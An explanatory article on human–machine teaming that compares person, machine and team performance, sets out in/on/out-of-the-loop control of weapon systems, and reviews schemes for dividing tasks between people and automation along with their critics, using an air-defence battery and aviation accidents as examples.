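# Human–machine teaming: when people and automation do better together, and how to divide the work

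## The three-way comparison of person, machine and team

Human–machine teaming means giving a task to people and automated systems jointly, in the hope that they do it better together than either would alone. Researchers study it mainly in human factors, a field between engineering and psychology that examines how people work with technical systems. They want to know whether the combination does better, and how to divide the work so that it does.

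An air-defence commander, for example, has three ways to get each aircraft on a radar screen labelled friendly or hostile. An operator can label the aircraft alone, using the radar track, the radio and the flight plans. Software can label them alone from the same data. Or the software can suggest a label beside each track, which the operator accepts or overrules.

### Teams and the division of work

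A human–machine team, in the broad sense, is one or more people and one or more automated systems judged by their combined output. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses a similar definition but adds that the task must require collaboration and coordination. The academies' committee also says that a machine can be a team member without resembling a person, and that calling it one does not imply any loss of human control.

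Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) define teaming more strictly in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department. They reserve the term for machines that share an understanding of the situation with their human partners, communicate in both directions and trade tasks as circumstances change. By that standard, a soldier who flies a drone with image-recognition software is using a tool, although the UK Ministry of Defence's looser description of teaming would cover the case. The strict definition matters to someone designing the communication between the partners. It matters much less for counting right and wrong labels, because operator and software produce a joint answer either way, so the broad definition is better for comparing performance.

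Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system a person does, which a machine does, and which they share. On the radar screen, a designer might let software detect and follow the aircraft, have both partners label them, and leave the decision to fire to the operator. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) separates two ways of sharing a task, delegation, where only one partner's judgement decides each case, and integration, where both judge the same case and someone combines the two judgements. Software delegates when it labels the easy tracks and passes the hard ones to the operator. If it instead suggests a label for every track, someone has to combine its suggestions with the operator's own judgements, which is integration.

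### Augmentation and synergy

In an invented example, 100 aircraft cross the screen and half of them are hostile. The operator alone labels 80 correctly, and the software alone labels 90 correctly. When the operator can see the software's labels, the operator gets 86 right.

The team has gained six aircraft on the operator. This is augmentation: the team does better than the person alone. It has also lost four aircraft against the software, so it falls short of synergy, which requires the team to do better than whichever of the person alone and the machine alone is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, draw the distinction this way; other authors write "complementarity" for synergy. Campagner and colleagues put it as two inequalities that must both hold. Let X be the true state of the case, H the person's judgement, A the machine's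 and F the final decision. Then synergy means

- Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X), the final decision is right more often than the machine, and
- Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), the final decision is right more often than the person.

Augmentation is the second inequality on its own.

The loss of four aircraft comes from the cases where operator and software disagree. Suppose both are right on 74 aircraft and both wrong on 4, while only the operator is right on 6 and only the software on 16. An operator who always accepted the software's label would get 16 of the 22 disputed aircraft right, for a total of 90, the same as the software alone. The operator here accepts the software's label on 8 of the 16 aircraft where it is correct, and rejects it on 4 of the 6 where it is wrong. That makes 12 of the 22 right, and a total of 86. Researchers call acting on the machine's output reliance, which is appropriate when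 the machine is right and inappropriate when it is wrong. The operator relied on the software too little in eight cases and too much in two. To beat the software, the team would have to get at least 17 of the 22 disputed aircraft right.

Accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of performance. If only 10 of the 100 aircraft had been hostile, software that labelled every aircraft friendly would also have scored 90, but it would have missed every attacker. Time also matters, because a correct label is of little use after the aircraft has released its weapons. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes scoring teams on accuracy, time, stability across conditions, mental effort and recovery from misunderstandings. A team may show synergy on one of these measures and fall behind on another, so a claim of synergy should include the measure used.

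### Two questions, three measurements

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2014) describes a prevailing engineering view that designers should automate as much as possible, with many control engineers regarding the human as a disturbance to remove. "Man versus machine" is the question that goes with this view, and two measurements are enough to answer it. If the software scores 90 and the operator scores 80, the software replaces the operator.

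"Man plus machine" concerns how to design the joint system: what the operator sees, when, and who has the last word. Comparing the operator with the software cannot settle this, because it doesn't measure how they perform as a team. A display showing the software's confidence in each label might raise the team's score from 86 to 93 with the same operator and software. The operator scored lower than the software but could still be useful, because there were six aircraft that only the operator labelled correctly. The table uses the invented scores to show what each choice of measurements can settle.

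| Measurements | What they settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Person 80, machine 90 | Which does better alone | Whether a team would beat both |
| Person 80, team 86 | Augmentation | Whether the machine alone would do better still |
| Machine 90, team 86 | Whether the person adds to the machine | Whether the machine adds to the person |
| All three | Augmentation and synergy | Whether another design of the team would do better |

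Many studies compare people with and without AI but don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Only 171, under 9 percent, included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that the AI helped, but not that the person was worth keeping in the process. This is a serious gap because the pooled results show augmentation but no synergy.

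A comparison can also leave out the person's score. Cummings holds that human and computer together are far more powerful than either alone, especially under uncertainty, and cites a search task in which one operator coaching a team of robots got results up to 50 percent better than the automation alone. She gives no figure for the person alone, and there may be no meaningful one if a single person cannot steer several robots by hand. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues required all three scores, and they acknowledge that it therefore excluded tasks that one partner cannot do at all.

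Measuring the machine alone can reverse a decision based only on comparing people with and without its help. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans,"* Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same X-rays or skin lesions with and without AI support, covering 8,723 readings in six settings. They scored each stated probability by how close it came to the true diagnosis, with 1 as a perfect score. In all six settings, the assisted clinicians scored higher than the unassisted clinicians but lower than the model alone. For melanoma with plain AI support, they scored 0.084 higher than unassisted clinicians and 0.021 lower than the model. The gains for chest X-rays were smaller, and in two of the four X-ray settings they were less than one and a half standard errors, so it is uncertain whether AI support helped the clinicians there at all.

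Khosravi and Huo compare these results with a coding benchmark on which the agent alone passed 0.67 percent of tasks, the human alone 18.89 percent and the two together 31.11 percent, which is strong synergy. But the benchmark's makers designed it for collaboration, so it is better evidence of what teams can achieve than of how they perform in programming generally.

Cost explains part of the gap in the evidence. An organisation that already uses a team sees only the team's results. To learn how the person or the software would do alone, it must repeat the same cases with only one of them. Khosravi and Huo treat this as a budgeting problem, in which the organisation chooses which cases to repeat, and in which condition, to find out whether the team's gain over each baseline exceeds a required minimum. The expert's time is usually the most expensive part. If the software suggests a label for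 every aircraft, its score alone is already in the log, so a study saves almost nothing by leaving that score out.

Augmentation alone can still be a fair goal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. Even then, the machine's score on its own is useful because it shows how many errors the human step adds. In the radar example, that step adds four wrong labels in every hundred, which a government may well accept in order to have a person responsible.

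### In, on and out of the loop

A commander's options for using a weapon system depend on how much it may do without a person. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without either check. For example, an air-defence battery might wait for the operator to approve, start a countdown that the operator can cancel, or fire based only on the software's classification of a target.

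These phrases have spread well beyond weapons engineering, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds them in the language of technology companies, legal scholars and US nuclear policy. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has its own terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) matches to the loop. In-the-loop weapons are "semi-autonomous" and engage only targets that a human operator has selected. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance after launch. On-the-loop weapons let an operator monitor and halt their engagements. Out-of-the-loop weapons select and engage targets by themselves once activated. The service's 2026 *Defense Primer* points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit this last kind.

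"On the loop" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. In the weapons directive, it implies that the operator can stop an engagement. The National Academies use it for systems that work too fast, or on too many cases, for anyone to be expected to step in before an error occurs; people can only switch the automation off or adjust it afterwards. Human Rights Watch (2013) allows for this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. An operator with three seconds to cancel a launch is on the loop by the directive's wording, but whether three seconds is enough needs to be tested.

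Human-factors researchers also use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise a task instead of doing it. The loss becomes apparent when those people must take over. An "out-of-the-loop weapon" is a different concept.

The same operator and software can form more than one team, and a score for one arrangement does not carry over to another in the three-way comparison. An operator in the loop must approve each shot, so hesitating may let a hostile aircraft through. When the operator is on the loop, the system acts on the software's label unless the operator overrides it, and hesitating may instead result in a friendly aircraft being shot down.

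### Fixed automation and systems that learn

Older air-defence software follows rules written by engineers, for instance that an aircraft is hostile if it is outside the civil corridors and gives no identification signal. The National Academies class such software as automation, along with purely mechanical devices. A learning system derives its own rule from past examples, such as thousands of radar tracks with known identities, and often nobody can state the rule in words.

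This affects how long a measurement stays valid. A learned rule loses accuracy when the relation between the data and the right answer changes, as it would if an enemy adopted the flight profile of an airliner. Engineers call this model drift. Written rules fail under the same change, but an engineer can usually find the broken assumption by reading them. If the developers retrain the system, the machine's score changes again, and operators who learned when to trust the old version may misjudge the new one.

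### Where the question came from

The question took shape in aviation in 1951, when a US National Research Council committee compared the strengths of people and machines before the design of a national air-traffic control system. Rickli and colleagues attribute the armed forces' later interest to the growing number of robots on the battlefield (they cite reported Ukrainian losses of over 10,000 drones a month) and to the expected benefits of autonomy. They say commanders expect autonomous systems to keep working when the enemy jams communications, speed up operations, reduce the strain on operators and put fewer soldiers in danger. They also judged in 2024 that AI was still too brittle to fight unsupervised, and that ethical objections to machines using lethal force alone remained strong. Better software would weaken the practical case for keeping a person in the team, but not the ethical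 one.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can show that under certain conditions no team will beat its better member, whatever the display or training, but finding out how often those conditions hold requires observation.

Laboratory experiments come closest to the full comparison. The experimenter knows the right answers, can run all three arrangements on the same cases, and can change one feature at a time to see its effect. But the experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into types. The largest group, with 18 studies, looked at pairs, typically one person and one AI classifying objects. Another 11 looked at larger teams in aviation, military or space settings. Meta-analyses pool many experiments and can show which features are associated with better results, but those features occur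 together, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such patterns in their 2026 data as hypotheses for new experiments.

Military trials can use trained officers and realistic tasks, but their weak point is often the choice of comparison. A trial that compares officers with software can help show whether the software could replace them, but it gives a designer little evidence about how the two would perform as a team.

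Accident investigations are the best source on how a team fails in service. They reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how operators and automation reached a wrong decision together. But they can't provide a failure rate, because they examine disasters rather than all engagements, and they can seldom establish what the person or the machine would have done alone. Reports from recent wars show how armies use these systems under time pressure, but the two sides often dispute who the target was, and without knowing that, nobody can judge whether the person, the machine or the team was right.

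## Rules for dividing tasks between people and machines

A designer has to divide the work before there is a team to test. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), engineering psychologists work backwards from the output a system must produce to the functions it needs, then predict whether a person or a machine would perform each function more reliably and economically. The prediction is the hard part, and since 1951 researchers have proposed several rules for making it.

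The air-defence battery is a useful case for comparing these rules because an engagement has four distinct steps: detecting and tracking an aircraft, identifying it as friendly or hostile, deciding whether to engage it, and firing.

### The Fitts list

The best-known rule comes from the 1951 comparison of people and machines for US air traffic control. The Air Navigation Development Board had paid ten psychologists to work out what research it needed on the people who would run the planned system. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report, which is why the list carries his name. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, considered four possible roles for human controllers. They might have no role at all, monitor an automatic system, carry out a few critical functions, or stay in charge with the help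 of better displays and computers. To help the board choose, the psychologists listed what each side appeared to do better:

| People surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals and applying great force with precision |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
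| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of these statements rested on measurements. In one experiment, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds from first seeing their instruments to moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. The psychologists admitted that other statements were "little better than informed opinions". For instance, they wrote that an experienced controller used judgment in a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar ones he had seen or heard about. They also warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, which is why they put "present-day" in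 both headings.

Taken literally, the list assigns each function to whichever partner performs it better. In the battery, the machine handles firing because it is fast and precise. The operator handles identification, which depends on perceiving patterns and recalling similar tracks, and the decision to engage, which takes judgment. Detection is harder to assign because statements in the list conflict, and the list has no rule for weighing them. The first statement in the left column makes spotting a faint echo on the screen a job for the human eye, but following dozens of tracks for hours is both routine and simultaneous, which puts it in the right column.

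Fitts and colleagues would probably not have given an operator that watch. They cited evidence that people become bored and inattentive when they are inactive for long periods, and concluded that a person who only monitors an automatic system is badly placed to take over when it fails. They therefore recommended that machines monitor people. For example, they wanted equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. The equivalent in air defence would be software that blocks a launch against any aircraft inside a civil corridor. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in his foreword that readers might dispute this advice and that experiments could settle the matter.

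### Automating whatever engineers can automate

Under another rule, designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operator, without comparing the abilities of people and machines. Human-factors researchers call this the left-over principle. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes the version common in industrial plants, the "classic" approach, in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

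In an older missile battery, the radar processor would detect aircraft, written rules would label the aircraft they covered, and the launcher would fire and guide the missile. The operator would handle the unlabelled aircraft and the breakdowns. If engineers then installed a learned classifier that labels every aircraft, and added a rule to fire at anything it labels hostile, the operator would handle only the breakdowns.

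The operator's share of the work shrinks as engineering improves, regardless of how well the operator was doing the job. The principle also does not ensure that a person can do the work that remains. In the updated battery, the operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails, a role that Fitts and colleagues considered one of the worst for keeping someone alert.

### Levels of authority

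Both rules treat a function as belonging to one partner or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, worked on a problem where that was plainly too crude. An operator on the surface controls a vehicle with mechanical arms on the seabed, and a computer can take over some of the control without taking all of it. Their scale of ten levels describes how much authority the computer has. In the later wording that Cummings reprints, the levels run roughly as follows:

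1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
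10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

For the decision to fire, level 5 has a human in the loop and level 6 has a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, nobody can prevent that particular shot. Aviation specialists use the same scale. An article on the safety website SKYbrary places the decision aids then appearing on air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5.

The levels are ranked, with no fixed distance between them. Moving from level 2 to level 3 shortens the list of options, while moving from 5 to 6 makes the system act if the operator does nothing. The scale also has no level for the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues preferred, in which the person acts and the machine can veto. The scale only describes designs, so a designer choosing between levels 5 and 6 needs some other argument.

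### Stages and the degree of automation

A single level of automation cannot describe a whole battery, because the software may have full authority over detection and none over firing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. The stages match the four steps of the engagement almost exactly, with detection as acquisition and identification as analysis.

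The model also includes criteria for choosing the levels. The designer first considers how a proposed level would affect the people who work with it, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. For the battery, high automation of detection is easy to defend because an operator can drop a false track with little harm done. Identification might get a middle level, with software suggesting labels that the operator can change. Nobody can undo a wrong shot, which is a reason to require an operator's approval before the system fires automatically. If the target is a missile due to hit within seconds, waiting for approval may do more harm than an occasional wrong shot, and the same criteria then favour a veto or no human check. The designer has to state these possible consequences, but the model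 has no formula for weighing a destroyed airliner against a destroyed battery.

Stages and levels together define the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if its level is at least as high at each of the four stages and higher at one or more. For example, an air-defense battery that detects and labels aircraft has a lower degree than one that does the same and also recommends which aircraft to engage.

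Some pairs of systems do not fit this ordering. Suppose the operator of another battery labels every aircraft by hand, but the battery chooses the weapon and fires by itself as soon as the operator enters "hostile". It has more automation of decision and action than the first of those batteries, which only labels aircraft, but less automation of analysis. Researchers commonly count automation of a later stage as the higher degree, so the battery that fires by itself ranks higher. A single figure for degree would hide how different the two operators' jobs are, so it is better to give the level of automation at each of the four stages. Experiments such as Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) test how changing these levels affects performance.

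### Behaviour and uncertainty

Cummings had spent more than a decade trying to get engineers to consider the operator early in a design, and had taught them the lists and scales along the way. She found that a different picture worked better. It starts from three kinds of behaviour distinguished by Jens Rasmussen in 1983, to which she adds a fourth:

- Skill-based behaviour is a trained, nearly automatic response to an error signal, the difference between the actual and the intended state. A pilot who sees the aircraft drifting off its heading and corrects it is using a skill.
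- Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure. When an engine warning light comes on, the pilot looks up the procedure and carries it out. The difficulty lies in recognising which procedure applies.
- Knowledge-based behaviour forms a plan from a mental model of how things work, in a situation that no procedure settles.
- Expertise is knowledge that someone has had to use under very different and uncertain conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert, by this definition, than one with the same hours and no failures.

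Her second axis is uncertainty, which is high when the available information is not enough to tell what the situation is. It can come from outside the system, as with birds near an airport, or from inside, as with a failing sensor or an operator whose performance varies. Uncertainty tends to rise as tasks move from skills to expertise, and the relative strength shifts from computers to humans. Cummings treats both axes as continuous, with no sharp thresholds.

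Autopilots are her clearest case for automation. Holding heading, altitude and airspeed is a skill-based task, and gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation measure the aircraft's state more precisely than a pilot can. The computer corrects errors almost at once, while a person responds after a lag of about half a second and struggles to sustain attention beyond 20 to 30 minutes. This advantage depends on reliable sensors. Robotic surgery was also a skill-based task, but in 2014 surgeons still steered the instruments themselves because the tools lacked sensors reliable enough for automatic error correction.

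Path planning is rule-based, and Cummings considers it a good place for people and computers to collaborate. Given the rules of traffic flow, an algorithm finds the fastest route more quickly than any person. But it can use only the variables its designers included. If the algorithm has no data about an accident, a storm or an enemy unit on the route, the "optimal" route may be slow or impassable. A person who knows about the obstacle can reject the route and ask for another. Under time pressure, a good enough route now may also be better than the best one later, and the definition of "best" may have changed.

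The landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 illustrates how work can be divided by kind of behaviour. After the engines failed, the captain had to choose between trying to reach a nearby airport and ditching in the river. Cummings classes this choice as knowledge-based because the captain made it by running through the possibilities in his head. Meanwhile, the Airbus's flight-control system trimmed the aircraft, computed the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. Cummings calls this support critical to the outcome, though we cannot tell from one successful landing how the captain would have done without it.

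Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its airspeed probes and gave the pilots false readings. Steady flight is normally the best candidate for automation, but one sensor failure made it highly uncertain. Cummings attributes the crash to pilot error and says the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. The crash counts against treating her diagram as a rule for handing uncertain tasks to people. High uncertainty is a reason to distrust the machine, but the person available may not do better.

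She considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, automation can organise and filter the data. Where expertise is needed, human reasoning is superior and automation should serve as an aid. She also advises designers to ask whether a person could make up for the machine's weaknesses without being overloaded.

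In the air-defence example, the same step can therefore need different treatment for different aircraft. An airliner on its filed route with a working transponder (the device that answers radar with an identity code) is a rule-based case that software can label. An aircraft that sends no transponder signal and is descending towards the battery may have hostile intent or an electrical fault, and working out which takes knowledge and perhaps expertise. Delegating case by case works only if the software can identify which tracks are uncertain, and a hostile aircraft transmitting a stolen civil code would look like an easy case. Cummings offers no measure of uncertainty and no threshold for passing a case to the operator.

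### Where the schemes disagree

The table shows how a designer might apply each scheme to the battery. The ten levels appear within the stage model because they don't assign any step on their own.

| Step | Fitts list, taken literally | Left-over principle | Stages and levels | Cummings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Faint signals to the person, routine tracking to the machine | Machine | Machine, at a high level | Machine, if the radar is reliable |
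| Identify | Person | Machine, wherever it can produce a label | Machine suggests, person can change the label | Machine for clear cases, person with support for uncertain ones |
| Decide | Person | Machine, once engineers have a firing rule | Approval or veto, depending on time and the cost of errors | Person with support, unless tested rules cover the case |
| Fire | Machine | Machine | Machine, after the approval or veto period | Machine |

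The schemes agree on who should carry out the launch and differ most on identification, where the invented scores are 90 for the software and 80 for the operator. The 1951 statements about patterns and recall assign identification to the operator, but the rule behind them, that the better performer should do the job, assigns it to the software. Either way, one partner labels everything. If that partner is the software, the six aircraft that only the operator got right are mislabeled. Cummings's approach could correct those labels if the six are among the tracks that the software passes to the operator. With a display that suggests a label for every track, the operator could correct all six but could also overrule correct labels.

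The disagreement over the decision to engage has less to do with ability. The rule "fire at anything labelled hostile" takes one line of code, so the decision is easy to automate under the left-over principle. Under the stage model, the choice of whether to automate it also depends on the consequences of a wrong shot. None of the schemes separately addresses the argument that a person should be responsible for the shot even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

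### What machines have overtaken

Several human advantages on the 1951 list no longer hold in general. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) reported that computers surpassed people, under certain conditions, at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general-knowledge questions. In the X-ray and skin-lesion studies that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, the model alone outscored the clinicians it assisted. The need for pattern perception alone is therefore a poor reason to give a task to a person.

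In 1951, Fitts and colleagues defined inductive reasoning as forming new principles from masses of data, and wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could do it. Learning systems now do a modest version of this. They also listed long-term memory with selective recall as a human strength, but computers that answer questions from very large stores of text have made that doubtful too.

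The 2014 claims did not last as long. Cummings wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human vision in many respects, and that knowledge-based reasoning was "for now" outside the realm of computers. The medical results contradict the first claim for at least some kinds of images. The second claim no longer holds in general either, because generative AI drafts plans and writes software for problems that no stored procedure covers. This doesn't show how well a system reasons in an unfamiliar air battle, because a change in the enemy's behaviour can cause model drift.

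The machine column of the Fitts list has held up much better. Machines are still faster, more consistent and better at doing many things at once, and the gap has widened. Cummings's condition about sensors also still applies, because an airspeed probe can ice over however good the reasoning software is. Levels and stages are the least affected, since they describe who has authority over what rather than ability. A designer in 2026 can use them unchanged, but should replace the statements about what people do better with recent measurements on the task itself.

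### Why designers still use the Fitts list

In 1962, long before machines caught up with people, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make such a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers can presumably build a machine to do it as well or better. Any list of human advantages would then be a list of functions psychologists do not yet understand. De Winter and Dodou quote this and decades of other criticism, including the charge that such lists assume a machine can simply take a person's place. They also cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the allocation technique practitioners used most.

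Their explanation is that the list works as a scientific theory, one that accounts for the allocation decisions people make, even if it is a poor design manual. They judge it by six criteria from the philosophy of science and cognitive modelling:

- It is plausible, because designers do tend to automate what machines do better.
- It has explanatory adequacy, since its statements are consistent with one another and draw on research into attention, memory and fatigue.
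- It is interpretable, and an engineer with no training in psychology can follow it.
- It is simple. Some rivals need elaborate calculations for small problems, such as a queueing model of the driver's mind to time the messages in a car.
- It has descriptive adequacy. In most automated systems, machines collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose and plan.
- It generalises across physical and mental functions and, they argue with more hesitation, across time.

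The list's simplicity and ease of understanding are convincing reasons for its popularity. Its match with real systems is weaker evidence, because engineers who learned the list will tend to build systems that fit it. Whether the list still holds also depends on what counts as the theory. The general rule, "Automate what machines do better," applies as well in 2026 as it did in 1951, but only because it doesn't specify what machines do better. The eleven statements are testable, and de Winter and Dodou concede that some may no longer be valid.

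*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance on allocation still rests mainly on work from 1983. The review selected 123 sources from 8,729 search results and the reference lists of the papers found. Few sources mentioned Fitts, but most followed the logic of his list, assigning perception and routine work to machines and decisions to people. About 39 percent used purely qualitative methods, 24 percent quantitative methods and 27 percent a mixture, with no significant shift towards quantitative methods over the years. The review says that AI now rivals or exceeds people in some tasks once considered uniquely human, yet it also explains the preference for human decisions by machines' lack of judgment and expertise. The publication dates in its chart end around 2021,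 so that explanation is of little use for judging current systems.

The review also found strong support for dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between partners during the work. In one assembly system, an algorithm first divides tasks between a worker and a robot according to what each task demands. It then monitors the worker's speed and errors, gives the robot more tasks if the worker falls behind, and returns them when the worker's performance recovers. In a battery, operators could similarly label every track on a quiet day and hand the clear cases to software during a mass raid. All the papers in the review that discussed keeping people in the loop favoured dynamic over fixed allocation. But many of these papers were proposing such methods, and a count of papers does not measure the size of the benefit. The review has not been peer reviewed, and it left out research on driving.

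Most of these papers recommend a moderate level of automation, which Dickerson and colleagues identify as level 5, where the machine acts only if the operator approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes. Grouping the two may be reasonable for a reactor valve that an operator can reopen. They should be treated separately for a missile launch, because if the operator hesitates, a level 5 system holds fire but a level 6 system can launch.

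## The objection that automation changes the human's job

The Fitts list and the left-over principle both treat work as a set of separate functions. The designer moves some of them to the machine, and the operator carries on with the rest. Critics have argued since the 1960s that the rest does not stay the same. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, and in practice these are engineering terms such as speed and precision.
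2. When a machine takes over a function, the person gets new tasks, such as setting the machine up, watching it and correcting it.
3. People stay good at the difficult parts of a job partly by doing the easy parts, which are the ones the machine takes.
4. A comparison made before the change is therefore a poor guide to how well the person will do afterwards.

The critics conclude that designers should plan how the partners will work together. Some also want designers to stop asking who does what. In the air-defence example, the operator's score of 80 comes from labelling every aircraft by hand. After a year of watching software label them, the same operator would be doing a different job and might score lower.

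### Jordan: people and machines are complementary

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted every fact on the Fitts list but rejected comparing people with machines. His main argument, quoted by De Winter and Dodou, was that a person who is comparable to a machine can also be replaced by one. Fitts had admitted in 1962 that a machine could probably take over any well-understood human function, so a designer who compares the two function by function will keep finding reasons to remove the person. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, and that designers should look for ways to combine the consistency of machines, which have no flexibility, with the flexibility of people, who are inconsistent.

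De Winter and Dodou answer that the 1951 list credited people with abilities nobody could describe mechanically, including inductive reasoning. That answer is weaker now that learning systems have acquired some of those abilities. The same progress weakens Jordan's contrast, because machines now have some flexibility too. A weaker form of complementarity does not depend on any fixed contrast. Two partners can complement each other whenever they make mistakes on different cases, as with the six aircraft that only the operator labelled correctly. A designer can measure whether they do.

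### Bainbridge: the hard parts, with less practice

Bainbridge wrote about plant operators who monitored an automatic system and, when it went wrong, took over or called someone more experienced. She argued that automation undermines the abilities needed for both monitoring and taking over.

When automation takes over control, operators first lose manual skill, because timing and fine control deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a novice when taking over. If the output then swings up and down, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. The fault that made the takeover necessary also tends to demand unusual actions, so an operator whose skill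 has declined needs more of it than usual.

Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but an operator responding to a sudden failure has to act without it.

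Monitoring is no easier. People's attention lapses when little happens, so they need an alarm to alert them to problems, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In the radar example, an operator who overruled the software at every disagreement would lower the team's score from 90 to 80.

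Some of her remedies are simple. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Where shutting down is cheap and easy, it should be automatic. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

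Training has limits too, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the human factors profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability and control it through training, procedures and automation. The paper argues that few of those measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances.

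Bainbridge's short review cites experiments with mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in another, which used a busy cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot. She inferred that automation helps most when the workload is high. Her argument shows that designers should expect problems when people take over from automation, but experiments are needed to measure how much performance suffers.

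### Dekker and Woods: new work in place of old

Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked allocation lists more directly in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that such lists assume a machine can substitute for a person while everything else stays the same, which critics call the substitution myth. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Using a computer's strength to offset a human weakness therefore also gives people new strengths and weaknesses.

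A pilot descending towards an airport illustrates the argument. Flying by hand, the pilot lowers the nose, adjusts the power and watches the instruments. With an autopilot, the pilot instead has to

- choose how to specify the descent, for example as an angle or as a vertical speed,
- enter the number and check which mode the autopilot is in,
- work out what the aircraft should do next and compare this with what it does, and
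- decide, if the two differ, whether to reprogram the autopilot or take over.

This work brings its own errors. *Autonomous Horizons*, a presentation Zacharias gave as the US Air Force's chief scientist, describes the fatal crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew intended to descend at 3.3 degrees and entered 3.3, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode and took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute. A pilot flying by hand cannot make that mistake. In another case, the crew of a DC-10 set the autopilot to climb at a constant vertical speed. As the aircraft gained altitude, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain that speed until the wings stalled. The aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet before the crew recovered.

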